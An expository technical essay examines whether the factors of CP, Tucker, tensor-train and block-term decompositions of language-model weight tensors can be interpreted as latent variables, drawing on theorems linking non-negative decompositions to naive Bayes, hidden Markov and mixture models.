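# Whether tensor factors of neural network weights can be read as latent variables

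## Weight tensors, their decompositions and the latent-variable claim

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, large arrays of numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Most of these arrays are matrices, but some have a natural third or fourth index, and rearranging a matrix's entries can give it more indices. An array with any number of indices is called a tensor. A tensor decomposition writes a tensor, exactly or approximately, as a combination of smaller arrays called factors. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), traces these methods to psychometrics and quantum many-body physics, where they were developed independently. Machine-learning engineers use them mostly to shrink models, because the factors can hold far fewer numbers than the original tensor.

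Data analysts, by contrast, decompose a table of observations because they suspect that a few hidden causes produced it and hope to recover them. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) says that classical tensor decomposition typically aims to recover "ground-truth latent factors". *T-GINEE* (2026), a method for networks whose nodes have several kinds of link, is a typical case. One of its factor matrices has a row for each node and a column for each component, and the paper interprets the columns as latent roles that nodes play. *Tensor Methods* (2026), a paper on materials design, even says that classical tensor models produce interpretable factors "for free".

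A language model's weights are set by training to lower a loss. They can be negative, and they are not observations sampled from a population, so the factors of a weight tensor can't automatically be read as latent variables, such as topics, syntactic roles or concepts, in the way that factors of observed data often are. Whether they can be depends on which decomposition is used, where the tensor's indices came from, and what "latent variable" is taken to mean.

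### Tensors and four ways to decompose them

Each index of a tensor is a mode, and the number of modes is the tensor's order. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications* (2014) gives space, time, frequency and trials as examples of modes, so repeated recordings from several sensors would form a tensor of order three, with modes for space, time and trials.

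The basic building block is the outer product. The outer product of three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ is a three-index array whose entry $(i,j,k)$ equals $a_i b_j c_k$. This array is called a rank-one tensor, and its slices along any one index all show the same pattern, differing only in strength and sign.

The **CP decomposition** (canonical polyadic) adds up several of these boxes:

$$X_{ijk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

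Each of the $R$ terms in the sum is a component, a simple pattern with overall weight $\lambda_r$. The smallest $R$ that reproduces the tensor exactly is its rank. Computing the rank is NP-hard, as Tarasov and colleagues note, so practitioners choose $R$ by rule of thumb. This matters for the latent-variable reading because, if every component is supposed to be a topic, whoever chooses $R$ also chooses the number of topics.

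The **Tucker decomposition** allows more mixing. It has a factor matrix for each mode and a small core tensor $G$:

$$X_{ijk} \approx \sum_{p,q,s} G_{pqs}\, a_{ip}\, b_{jq}\, c_{ks}$$

In CP, column 3 of one factor matrix combines only with column 3 of the others. Tucker allows any combination of columns, one from each matrix, and its core tensor holds the weight of each combination. CP is the special case of Tucker in which the core is zero everywhere off its diagonal. Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, describe Tucker as a higher-order form of principal component analysis, which summarises data by a few directions of large variation.

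The **tensor train** (TT), which Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, set out in its numerical form, is a chain of matrix products:

$$X_{i_1 i_2 \ldots i_N} \approx G^{(1)}_{i_1} G^{(2)}_{i_2} \cdots G^{(N)}_{i_N}$$

The tensor-train format represents a tensor with one three-index array, called a core, for each mode. The index $i_1$ selects a matrix from the first core, $i_2$ selects one from the second, and so on. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product of all the selected matrices is one number, the tensor entry. Neighbouring cores share a bond index, which the matrix product sums over, and the number of values it takes is the bond dimension. Physicists call this format a matrix product state, or a matrix product operator when it represents a matrix and each core has one row index and one column index.

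The **block-term decomposition** (BT) is a sum of $K$ small Tucker decompositions, each with its own core and factor matrices:

$$X_{ijk} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{K} \sum_{p,q,s} G^{(n)}_{pqs}\, a^{(n)}_{ip}\, b^{(n)}_{jq}\, c^{(n)}_{ks}$$

In a block term decomposition, columns mix freely, but only within their own block. Tucker is the special case with one block, and CP is the case with many blocks of size one. The format would suit a concept that needs a few directions at once.

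A 100 × 100 × 100 tensor has a million entries. The table below gives the storage each decomposition format needs at modest ranks, and the part of each format that people tend to treat as the latent variable.

| Decomposition | Setting | Numbers stored | Candidate for the hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | 10 components | 3,000 (scales absorbed) | the component index |
| Tucker | 10 × 10 × 10 core | 4,000 | the columns of each factor matrix |
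| Tensor train | bond dimension 10 | 12,000 | the bond index |
| Block-term | 5 blocks, 2 × 2 × 2 cores | 3,040 | the block |

Unlike the other decompositions, CP has factors that are unique up to order and scale under known conditions. In a Tucker decomposition or a tensor train, one can multiply a factor by an invertible matrix and cancel the change in its neighbour without changing the tensor.

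### Natural modes and reshaped modes

A weight tensor gets its modes in one of two ways. Tarasov and colleagues call tensorisation mode-specific when the network's design supplies the modes, so that each index has a meaning before any decomposition. They call it imposed when someone splits a matrix index into several indices with smaller ranges.

Attention weights have the clearest natural modes. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, an attention layer lets each token take in information from earlier tokens through several heads working in parallel. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine which tokens it draws information from, as well as a value matrix and a share of an output matrix. Stacking these matrices across the whole model gives a tensor with five modes: layer, matrix type, head, model dimension and head dimension. The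 output matrix spans all heads, so one must first transpose it and split it into one block per head. LLaMA-3-8B, the running example in the survey, has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 key and value heads, so its matrices don't share a single head mode. The survey therefore uses one tensor for queries and outputs and another for keys and values.

Natural modes identify what the rows of a factor matrix refer to, but not what its columns mean. If a CP component of the attention stack has a large entry in row 7 of the head factor, then head 7 takes part in that component, but we still don't know what the component represents. The survey blurs this distinction at one point, when it describes TN-gram, which stores embeddings for sequences of $n$ tokens in CP form, as interpretable because each factor corresponds to a position in the sequence. This labels each factor matrix as a whole but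 doesn't explain any of its columns.

The attention stack has a further problem, because attention scores depend only on the product of a head's query matrix with its transposed key matrix. In a model without position-dependent rotations of queries and keys, one can therefore multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the key matrix without changing the network's behaviour. This changes the stacked tensor and may change its factors, so a decomposition can be well determined and still reflect an accident of training.

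The feed-forward layers have a natural tensor too, if one is willing to alter them slightly. In current models such a layer computes two linear projections of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two elementwise. Drop the nonlinear function and what remains is a bilinear layer. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) showed that linear operations and a third-order tensor are enough to express it exactly. Hidden unit $a$ takes the input $x$, computes the product $(u_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$, and adds the result to the output along a vector $w_a$. Summing over the $m$ hidden units gives

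$$y_o = \sum_{i,j} B_{oij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad B_{oij} = \sum_{a=1}^{m} w_{oa}\, u_{ai}\, v_{aj}$$

The first mode of $B$ indexes outputs and the other two index inputs. The formula on the right is already a CP decomposition, with one component per hidden unit. In *CP-MLPs*, Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this fact and give each of a unit's three vectors a role: $u_a$ detects a feature, $v_a$ reads a value, and $w_a$ writes to the output. Because the trained weights are already the factors, nobody has to run a decomposition algorithm on the full tensor, which at LLaMA-3-8B's width of 4,096 would have about 69 billion entries per layer. However, deployed models keep the nonlinear function, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

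The trained units are not necessarily the right components. The input enters twice, so swapping the two input modes of $B$ doesn't change the function, and only the part of the tensor that is symmetric in those modes has any effect. Arefin and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the identity $x_1^2 - x_2^2 = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. A network with untied units, which have separate detector and value vectors, can compute this function with one unit. A network with tied units, which each square a single projection, needs two. In general, a quadratic function whose matrix has $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative eigenvalues needs $n_+ + n_-$ tied units, while $\max(n_+, n_-)$ untied units are enough. The gap widens at degree three, where $x_1^2 x_2$ takes one untied unit and three tied ones. Counting components to count hidden variables therefore gives different answers for the same function,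 depending on which kind of component is allowed.

Even when the layer keeps its nonlinear function, one can stack its three matrices into a tensor whose first mode only indicates which matrix an entry belongs to. Tarasov and colleagues point out that this mode plays no part in the forward pass.

Modes can also be created by reshaping. *Tensor Networks for Big Data Analytics and Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (2014) defines tensorisation as the creation of very high-order tensors from lower-order data. Its attraction is compression. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Position*, work through the example of a 1000 × 1000 weight matrix. They split the row index into three indices of size 10, so that row number 437 becomes the digits 4, 3 and 7, and do the same with the column index. Then they fit a tensor train of three cores with bond dimension 20, where each core handles one row digit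 and one column digit. The two end cores hold 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 numbers each and the middle core holds 20 × 10 × 10 × 20 = 40,000. The total is 44,000 numbers instead of a million, a saving of 95.6 per cent.

The digits of a neuron's number usually mean nothing, because the neurons of a hidden layer could be renumbered without changing what the network computes, and the same digit would then group different neurons. An embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, has the same problem. Its rows are independent and it has no natural third mode, so engineers add modes, for instance by folding each row of 4,096 entries into an 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 block. The choice of folding affects what the factors can mean. It also changes the ranks of the decomposition, which have little to do with the ordinary rank of the matrix. Hamreras and colleagues note that a matrix of full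 rank can have small bond dimensions and a matrix of low rank can have large ones.

They nevertheless argue that bond indices create "latent spaces" which conventional networks lack, because one can unroll a tensor-train layer into a sequence of sparse linear layers. A bond index then becomes part of the width of an intermediate layer and takes on a definite set of values for every input. The algebra is correct, and these intermediate values are as real as any other activations in the network. But they also acknowledge that one can insert a matrix and its inverse at any bond, which changes the intermediate values without changing the layer's output.

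### Three readings of a factor

In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved variable in a probability model, whose values explain why the observed variables depend on one another. For example, the words "goal" and "referee" appear in the same newspaper articles more often than they would by chance. Suppose each article has a topic that is not labelled, and that among articles on sport the two words occur independently. Then the topic is a latent variable that explains the association.

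People who call a tensor factor a latent variable may mean this or one of two looser things, and each claim would need quite different evidence.

A *discrete latent variable* has a finite list of values, like the topics of a newspaper. If a tensor decomposition is read as describing such a variable, the component index $r$ runs over the values, $\lambda_r$ is the probability of value $r$, and the entries of the factor vectors are the probabilities of each observation given that value. For this to hold, the tensor has to be a table of probabilities, the $\lambda_r$ and the factor entries have to be non-negative, and the $\lambda_r$ and each factor vector have to sum to one. One would also want to know that no other set of factors fits equally well. Whatever the signs of its factors, a weight tensor is hard to read as a table of probabilities. The indices of an embedding table, for example,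 are a token and a coordinate, and it's unclear what it would mean to draw the two at random together. Forcing a table of weights into non-negative, normalised form gives a distribution over positions in the table, not over text.

A *continuous latent variable* takes real values, as ability does in the analysis of school tests. Ability varies from pupil to pupil, and each test depends on it to some degree, which can be negative. Negative entries in a factor vector are therefore compatible with this reading. The vector would be the direction along which the hidden quantity appears in the data or in the network's activations. But taking the dot product of any vector with an input gives a number, so getting a number for every input doesn't show that the vector corresponds to a latent variable. The continuous reading needs an assumption about how the hidden quantities generate the data and a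 theorem that decomposing a particular tensor recovers them. Such theorems exist for tensors that are averages over data. For weight tensors, the reading also needs an argument that training transferred the hidden quantities into the weights in a form that the decomposition can recover.

The third possibility is that a factor is a unit of the network's computation, a piece of the weights that does one job. This needs no probability model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the most explicit account of what would count as evidence for it. They split each weight matrix of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into a sum of rank-one matrices, allowing more of these than the matrix has rows or columns. A matrix has infinitely many such splits, so they select one by how its pieces affect the network's behaviour. On any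 one input, as few pieces as possible should matter, and any subset that includes those pieces should reproduce the output. Each piece should also be simple. They test this by ablation, removing pieces and measuring how the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote, however, that one would first have to accept that non-toy networks have such mechanisms at all.

Suppose one CP component of the attention stack is concentrated on two heads, both heads attend from a pronoun back to the noun it refers to, and a researcher names the component "coreference". If the component is a discrete latent variable, coreference is one of several states with definite probabilities, and the observed variables are independent once the state is known. If it is a continuous latent variable, each piece of text has some amount of coreference, that amount helped to generate the text, and the component's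 direction corresponds to that amount. If it is a unit of computation, deleting it makes the model worse at pronouns but leaves most other abilities intact, and deleting another component of similar size does not have the same effect. Inspecting the two heads, however carefully, establishes none of these readings. The ablation experiment would settle the third but provide very little evidence about the other two.

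### The claim of Tarasov and colleagues

In their survey's discussion of probabilistic models, Tarasov and colleagues warn that the factors obtained by decomposing a language model's embeddings, attention weights or activations are not guaranteed to stand for topics, grammatical roles or features of meaning. They write that a factor can be interpreted "in a probabilistic sense" only if the decomposition has no negative entries and its factors are normalised as probabilities. These conditions rarely hold in practice, they add, because most work on language models uses real-valued decompositions and optimises them for reconstruction error or for performance on a task.

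The claim about practice is easy to believe. The standard algorithms for Tucker and tensor-train decompositions use the singular value decomposition and produce factors with orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns can be orthogonal only if they are never non-zero in the same row. The output of these algorithms doesn't normally meet that condition, so the factors usually have negative entries.

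The qualifier "in a probabilistic sense" is important because non-negativity and normalisation are conditions for reading a factor as a discrete latent variable, but not as a continuous one or as a unit of computation. Taken strictly, the survey's argument shows that an ordinary factor of a weight tensor is not a probability, but the factor could still be meaningful.

Elsewhere the same survey applies another standard, uniqueness, which doesn't involve signs or normalisation. It says that CP is the only one of the formats with a uniqueness guarantee, and is therefore the natural choice when the factors themselves "are meant to carry meaning". It rejects the entries of Tucker factors as not directly interpretable because they lack this guarantee. The standard is reasonable, because if a different set of factors gives exactly the same tensor, then the set one finds depends partly on the algorithm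 or its starting point, and it would be odd to name its members after concepts. But uniqueness only makes a factor a property of the tensor, and it remains an open question whether that property corresponds to anything in language or to anything the network does.

A decomposition can meet either standard without meeting the other, as two small examples show. In the first example, two yes-or-no variables have probability 0.3 for each of the two matching outcomes and 0.2 for each of the two mismatches. A hidden variable could copy the first variable perfectly and predict the second with 60 per cent accuracy, or copy the second and predict the first with 60 per cent accuracy. Both explanations are non-negative and normalised and reproduce the probabilities exactly, but the hidden variable is different in each. In the second example, a bilinear layer with two inputs and two outputs computes $y_1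 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = -x_2^2$. Its tensor has two non-zero entries, 1 and −1, and apart from order and scale there is only one way to write it as two components. These components describe exactly what the layer does, although no probability model could contain the −1.

A common way to compress an embedding table is to fold it into a tensor and fit a tensor train to it by singular value decomposition, but the resulting tensor train meets neither standard.

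## Theorems on factors that are probabilities

Theorems about joint probability tables support the two conditions that Tarasov and colleagues set for a probabilistic reading, non-negativity and normalisation. A joint probability table gives the probability of every combination of values that several variables can take, so it is a tensor with one mode per variable and non-negative entries that sum to one. If a CP, tensor-train or block-term decomposition of the table has non-negative factors, it is a statistical model with hidden variables, and rescaling the factors gives the model's probabilities.

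### CP as a naive Bayes model

A naive Bayes model has one hidden variable, the class, and the observed variables are independent once the class is known. The newspaper example was of this kind, with the topic as the class. To produce a case, the model draws class $r$ with probability $P(r)$ and then draws each observed variable separately, from a distribution that depends only on $r$. For three observed variables this gives

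$$P(i,j,k) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} P(r)\,P(i\mid r)\,P(j\mid r)\,P(k\mid r)$$

This is the CP formula with probabilities as its weights and factor entries, so every naive Bayes model is a non-negative CP decomposition of its probability table. Lim and Comon (2009) prove the converse in *Nonnegative Approximations of Nonnegative Tensors*, by showing that any non-negative CP decomposition of a probability table can be rescaled into a naive Bayes model. They divide each factor vector by the sum of its entries and multiply the component's weight by the same sum. This leaves the tensor unchanged and makes every vector sum to one. The weights then add up to the sum of the tensor's entries, which is one for a probability table.

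The table below works this through for two unscaled components on three binary variables.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | (3, 1) becomes (3/4, 1/4) | (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/2) |
| Mode 2 | (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 3) becomes (1/4, 3/4) |
| Mode 3 | (1, 3) becomes (1/4, 3/4) | (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/2) |
| Product of the three sums | 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |
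| Prior probability | 32/48 = 2/3 | 16/48 = 1/3 |

The divisor is 48 because the eight entries of the original tensor add up to 48. In the entry where all three variables take their first value, component 1 contributes 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and component 2 contributes 1, so this combination has probability 4/48. Given this combination, the probability that the case came from class 1 is 3/4. Each component's share of an entry is the probability of its class given that combination of values.

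Lim and Comon identify the two-mode model, with one mode for documents and one for words, as probabilistic latent semantic indexing, in which the classes serve as topics.

However, every probability table has a hidden variable of this kind, if that variable can take enough values. The hidden variable can record the values of all the observed variables but one. Only one variable is then left to vary, so independence holds trivially. For $p$ variables with $d$ values each, this hidden variable needs $d^{\,p-1}$ values. A non-negative CP decomposition is therefore informative only if it has few components. The smallest possible number is the tensor's non-negative rank, which Johndrow, Bhattacharya and Dunson (2014), in *Tensor decompositions and sparse log-linear models*, restate as the smallest number of values a hidden variable needs to make the observed variables conditionally independent.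 Lim and Comon remark that earlier work had overlooked the need to require the smallest such variable, since conditional independence alone doesn't give a decomposition of minimal size. Even with the smallest hidden variable, the factors need not be unique, as the table with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 showed.

Non-negativity also has a practical benefit. Lim and Comon prove that a best non-negative approximation with a given number of components always exists. With signed components, a tensor of order three or more may have no best approximation, because two components can grow without limit while they cancel each other, and the fit keeps improving without ever reaching an optimum. Non-negative components can't cancel, and their weights add up to the sum of the approximating tensor's entries, so the weights stay bounded.

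### The tensor train as a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence using a hidden state that can change at every step. The model draws the next state given the current one, then draws an observed symbol given the new state. In a crude model of English, the states might be parts of speech and the symbols words.

*Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (Glasser, Sweke and colleagues, 2019) shows that the probability table of a hidden Markov model is a tensor train with non-negative cores. For symbol $x$, the core at step $k$ holds a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the probability of moving from state $a$ to state $b$, times the probability that state $b$ produces $x$. Multiplying these matrices along the sequence sums over every path through the hidden states. The bond index is the hidden state, and the bond dimension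 is the number of hidden states.

In the other direction, suppose that we have a tensor train whose cores are non-negative but otherwise arbitrary. Its entries are not probabilities yet, and dividing each core by its own sum isn't enough, because a large entry counts for little if it leads to a state from which the rest of the chain has small entries. What we need is the total weight of everything that can follow a given state. Starting from the right-hand end with $\beta_N = 1$, we compute these backward sums one core at a time:

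$$\beta_{k-1}(a) = \sum_{x}\sum_{b} G^{(k)}_{x}(a,b)\,\beta_k(b)$$

Here $G^{(k)}_x(a,b)$ is the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the matrix that symbol $x$ selects from core $k$. The last of these numbers, $\beta_0$, is the sum of all the entries in the full tensor. Tang, Chen and Ying (2026), in *Variational Inference and Density Estimation with Non-Negative Tensor of Hierarchical Tucker Format*, point out that the cost of this sum grows only linearly with the number of modes, although the number of entries grows exponentially. Each core is then rescaled as follows:

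$$P(x_k = x,\; h_k = b \mid h_{k-1} = a) = \frac{G^{(k)}_{x}(a,b)\,\beta_k(b)}{\beta_{k-1}(a)}$$

By the definition of $\beta_{k-1}(a)$, these numbers are non-negative and sum to one over $x$ and $b$ for each state $a$. If $\beta_{k-1}(a)$ is zero, no complete path with positive weight passes through state $a$, and we can delete that state. When we multiply the rescaled cores, each $\beta$ in a numerator cancels with the same $\beta$ in the next denominator. Only a division by $\beta_0$ remains, which normalises the whole table.

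The two components from the CP example also form a tensor train. The first core has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), for the first and second value of variable 1. The middle core has a diagonal matrix for each value of variable 2, with diagonals (1, 1) and (1, 3). The last core has the columns (1, 1) and (3, 1). Because the middle matrices are diagonal, the hidden state never changes along the chain, so naive Bayes is a special case of a hidden Markov model.

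Now let the state change. In the second middle matrix, put a 1 in row 1 and column 2, so that the chain can move from state 1 to state 2. The backward sums are (4, 2) after the middle core, (10, 8) before it, and 56 in total. The first step enters state 1 with probability 40/56 and state 2 with probability 16/56. From state 1, the middle step then has three possible outcomes:

- symbol 1, staying in state 1, with probability 1 × 4/10 = 0.4
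- symbol 2, staying in state 1, with probability 1 × 4/10 = 0.4
- symbol 2, moving to state 2, with probability 1 × 2/10 = 0.2

The chain can leave state 1 only when it produces symbol 2, so the symbol and the next state are drawn together. The model therefore emits symbols on transitions, whereas the textbook model emits them from states. One can convert it to the textbook form by enlarging the state to include either the latest symbol or the previous state. With $d$ symbols and $r$ bond values, this takes at most $\min(dr, r^2)$ states. Glasser and colleagues reach the same limit by splitting each core with a non-negative CP decomposition. The bond dimension thus equals the number of states only in the version that emits on transitions.

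The cores may also differ from position to position. State 1 at one bond then has no connection with state 1 at the next, so calling both "noun" would need a further argument.

### The block-term decomposition as a mixture

A single block of the block-term format is a Tucker decomposition. Johndrow and colleagues describe a non-negative Tucker decomposition of a probability table as a model with one hidden variable for each observed variable. Each observed variable depends only on its own hidden variable, and the columns of its factor matrix give the conditional probabilities. The core is the joint probability table of the hidden variables, so it contains all the dependence between them.

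A non-negative block-term decomposition adds up several such models, so it is a mixture of them. The mixture model draws a block, then one hidden value per mode from that block's core, and then each observed variable given its own hidden value. In a table of subject, verb and object triples taken from sentences, for example, the blocks might correspond to topics such as cookery and law. Within the cookery block, the subject, verb and object would each have a hidden type, and the core would hold the probability of each combination of types.

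Normalising works much as it did for CP. We divide each column of every factor matrix by its sum, and multiply each core entry by the sums of the three columns it combines. The entries of a block's new core then add up to the block's total weight. Dividing this weight by the total for all blocks gives the block's prior probability, and dividing the new core by the block's weight gives the joint distribution of the block's hidden variables.

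Knowing the block doesn't usually make the observed variables independent, because the core still links their hidden types. With its own hidden variables, the model reduces to naive Bayes only when the core is diagonal. The three hidden values in a block then always agree and amount to a single variable, and the class is the pair of block and diagonal position. (There is also a degenerate case, in which the core is one outer product. The hidden types are then independent of one another, they explain nothing, and the block itself is the class.)

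One can still convert a full core to naive Bayes form by treating each combination of hidden values as a separate class. Five blocks with 2 × 2 × 2 cores become a naive Bayes model with up to 40 classes, many of which share columns. Both models give exactly the same probability table, but the top hidden variable has 5 values in one and up to 40 in the other, so a researcher using them to count the topics in a corpus would get different answers.

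### Why rescaling can't repair signs

All three conversions use only multiplication and division by positive sums. One can therefore fit non-negative factors by any method and normalise them afterwards without losing accuracy. Normalisation is by far the weaker of the two conditions that Tarasov and colleagues set, since any non-negative decomposition can be made to meet it.

Rescaling cannot make a vector with both positive and negative entries non-negative, because multiplying by a constant changes all of its signs or none of them. The vector (2, −1), for example, sums to one but is not a probability distribution, because its entries lie outside the range from 0 to 1. In a tensor train, one can also insert a matrix and its inverse at any bond. This sometimes turns signed cores into non-negative ones of the same size, but often it can't, and the next example shows why.

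If the signed factors multiply out to a table with even one negative entry, the table isn't a probability distribution. Tang and colleagues point out that one then can't sensibly draw samples from it, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, is undefined. Their method first compresses the table into a signed format, because good algorithms exist for that. It then fits new non-negative factors to the result instead of correcting the signed ones, with a penalty that keeps every entry above zero. The accuracy lost on real data by requiring non-negative factors has to be measured, but part of the loss follows from algebra alone.

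Consider this matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing the matrix by 8 gives the joint probability table of two variables with four values each. Rows 1 and 4 add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do rows 2 and 3. Row 4 therefore equals row 2 plus row 3 minus row 1, so three components are enough to write the matrix exactly, and its ordinary rank is 3. But because of the subtraction, the component built on row 1 has a negative entry in its column, (1, 0, 0, −1).

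Without subtraction, three components are too few. A non-negative component can't be positive where $M$ is zero, because nothing could cancel it. Now look at the ones in row 1 column 1, row 2 column 3, row 3 column 2 and row 4 column 4. Suppose a single component covered the first two of these. Being an outer product, it would also be positive in row 1 column 3, where $M$ has a zero. The same thing happens for each of the other five pairs, so each of the four ones needs a component of its own, and the non-negative rank is 4. (Glasser and colleagues use the same matrix with its rows and columns in a different order.)

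No hidden variable with three values can produce this table, although three signed components reproduce it exactly. If the three components were latent classes, one of them would need a negative probability in some cases. The smallest hidden variable that can produce the table has four values, and a hidden variable with four values could be a copy of one of the observed variables.

### How far the ranks can drift apart

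Glasser and colleagues prove that for tensor trains the difference can be arbitrarily large, not only the difference between 3 and 4. They construct families of probability tables on $2N$ binary variables for which, as $N$ grows, the bond dimension stays small in one format but keeps increasing in another. One of the formats is the squared model, or Born machine, whose probabilities are the squares of the entries of a tensor train.

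| Compact format and its bond dimension | Competing format | Bond dimension the competitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed tensor train, 3 | Non-negative tensor train | grows at least in proportion to $N$ |
| Squared real tensor train, 2 | Non-negative tensor train | at least $N$ |
| Non-negative tensor train, 2 | Squared real tensor train | at least the number of primes up to $2^{N+1}$ |

The last row shows the most extreme result. For 20 binary variables, a two-state hidden Markov model (in the version that emits on transitions) matches a squared model with a bond dimension of about 300 or more. So no single format is the most compact for every table. Glasser and colleagues also note that the advantage of signed trains over non-negative ones follows from an older result that arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications, can be far smaller if they are allowed to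 subtract.

The construction behind the middle row is worth following, because it shows what a small signed bond can hold. Take two whole numbers $i$ and $j$ between 0 and $2^N - 1$, and let the probability of the pair be proportional to $(j-i)^2$. The square root $j - i$ is a matrix of rank 2. Now write each number in binary, so that the two numbers become $2N$ binary variables. This is the same trick that engineers use when they split the row and column indices of a weight matrix into digits. At each digit of $i$, the core multiplies the current bond vector either by the identity or by a matrix of the form

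$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -s \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $s$ is the place value of the digit. Multiplying the vector $(1, -t)$ by this matrix gives $(1, -(t+s))$. When all the digits of $i$ have been read, the bond vector is $(1, -i)$. A bond of dimension 2 has carried a running total with $2^N$ possible values from one half of the chain to the other. Someone who took the bond index for a hidden variable with two states would have misunderstood what the chain does. If it holds a latent variable of any kind, it is a number.

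These theorems are about exact equality. Glasser and colleagues leave open how much of the separation survives when a good approximation is enough, which is the more relevant case for trained networks because compressed layers are decomposed only approximately. Still, the theorems show that finding a signed tensor train of bond dimension 10 that fits a table well puts no upper limit on the number of hidden states needed to explain the table.

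### Squared models

A signed tensor train can be very compact, but it is hard to train on probabilities, because there is no simple way to keep all of its outputs non-negative. Squared models get around this. They compute a signed number $\psi(x)$ for each combination of values $x$ and define

$$P(x) = \frac{\psi(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} \psi(x')^2}$$

The idea comes from quantum mechanics, where Born's rule gives probabilities as squared amplitudes. The probabilities are valid whatever signs the factors have, so signed factors can belong to a probability model. For tensor trains, the normalizing sum is also easy to compute.

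In the squared model, the bond index is used to compute probabilities but has no probability distribution of its own. Suppose $\psi(x)$ is a sum over two values of a bond index, which contribute 0.6 and −0.6. The total is zero, so $x$ has probability zero, yet either contribution alone, once squared, would give $x$ a weight of 0.36. In a hidden Markov model, the probability that a particular hidden state produced $x$ is that state's share of the total. Here the two contributions cancel, so neither has a share.

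*Plastic Tensor Networks for Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Akamatsu, Harada and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of model directly. It uses tensor trees, in which small three-index tensors join the observed variables in a branching structure, and the fitting procedure can rearrange the branches. For a non-negative tree, the paper applies a non-negative CP decomposition to each tensor and reads off the states and transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model on the tree. In one test, the data came from a known tree with 16 observed variables, where each hidden node passed on its binary value unchanged with probability 0.8. The fitted trees had the right shape, and the extracted transition probabilities clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. The factors could therefore be read as discrete latent variables in this test, but the conditions were favorable because the data came from exactly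 the type of model being fitted.

The squared trees also found the right shape, but their tensors contain negative entries, so Akamatsu and colleagues could not read them in this way. Multiplying the two copies of the tree together gives an ordinary, unsquared tree, but this squares the bond dimension and doesn't guarantee non-negative entries. They conjecture that, under certain conditions, suitable changes of basis along the bonds would turn a squared tree into a non-negative one, but they leave open how to find these changes.

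The squared model did better in a harder test, in which the data consisted of 16 independent groups of three bits, with the third bit in each group being the exclusive-or of the other two. No two bits in such a group are correlated, and the non-negative method had trouble finding the groups from a random starting tree. The squared method found them. When the non-negative method started from the tree that the squared method had found, it kept the correct groups, and the researchers could then read its tensors as probabilities. Signed factors were useful here for finding the structure, and non-negative ones for saying what it was. (Spectral algorithms for learning hidden Markov models also pass through signed factors on their way to the probabilities.)

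Glasser and colleagues introduce an intermediate case, locally purified states, which square a tensor train with additional indices and then sum over those indices. At the same bond dimension, these models can represent every table that a non-negative train or a squared train can. Because the sum comes after the squaring, each of its terms is non-negative, so the additional indices are hidden variables with their own probabilities, but the bond indices inside the square are not. Whether an index is a discrete latent variable therefore depends on its position in the formula and can't be determined from the signs of the factors alone.

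### From probability tables to weights

All of these results begin with a table of probabilities. Two gaps separate such a table from an array of weights.

Neural network weights are negative about as often as they are positive. Sums of products of non-negative numbers can't be negative, so a weight tensor with even one negative entry has no exact non-negative factorisation of any size. One could make the entries non-negative first, but the result would depend on the method. For example, take the weight matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and add a constant $c$ to every entry. With $c = 1$ the rows become (2, 0) and (0, 2). As a probability table, this describes two variables that always agree, and a hidden variable with two values explains it completely. With $c = 10$ the rows become (11, 9) and (9, 11), which describe two variables that are almost independent. The original weights are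 the same in both cases, and the network gives no reason to prefer either constant. Taking absolute values would be worse here, since it turns every entry into 1 and leaves no structure to explain.

A network's weights can be negative because the network doesn't use them as probabilities. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding to a token's score therefore multiplies its unnormalised probability. For example, if one component of the final weight matrix contributes −2 to the score, it multiplies the unnormalised probability by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The components all act at once and their effects multiply, whereas in naive Bayes the components are alternatives and their probabilities add.

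Statisticians call models of this multiplicative type log-linear, and Johndrow and colleagues examine how they relate to latent classes. Suppose that one binary variable interacts with nine others, which don't interact among themselves. Two latent classes are then enough, since the first variable can serve as the class. If all ten variables interact in pairs, the log-linear model still has only 45 interaction parameters, but one of their upper bounds on the number of latent classes rises to 512, though a particular table may need fewer. The bound suggests that a structure that is simple in the scores can require many latent classes, so one shouldn't expect the components of a score matrix to match the latent classes of the distribution it produces.

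The other gap would remain even if every weight were positive, because the result would still be a distribution over positions in the array, not over text. A naive Bayes model fitted to a positive embedding table would give each token a probability equal to its row's share of the total weight, so a rare word with large entries would count as more probable than a common word with small ones. A class would be a set of tokens that have large entries in the same coordinates. Such a set may well be interesting, but its tokens needn't occur together in text.

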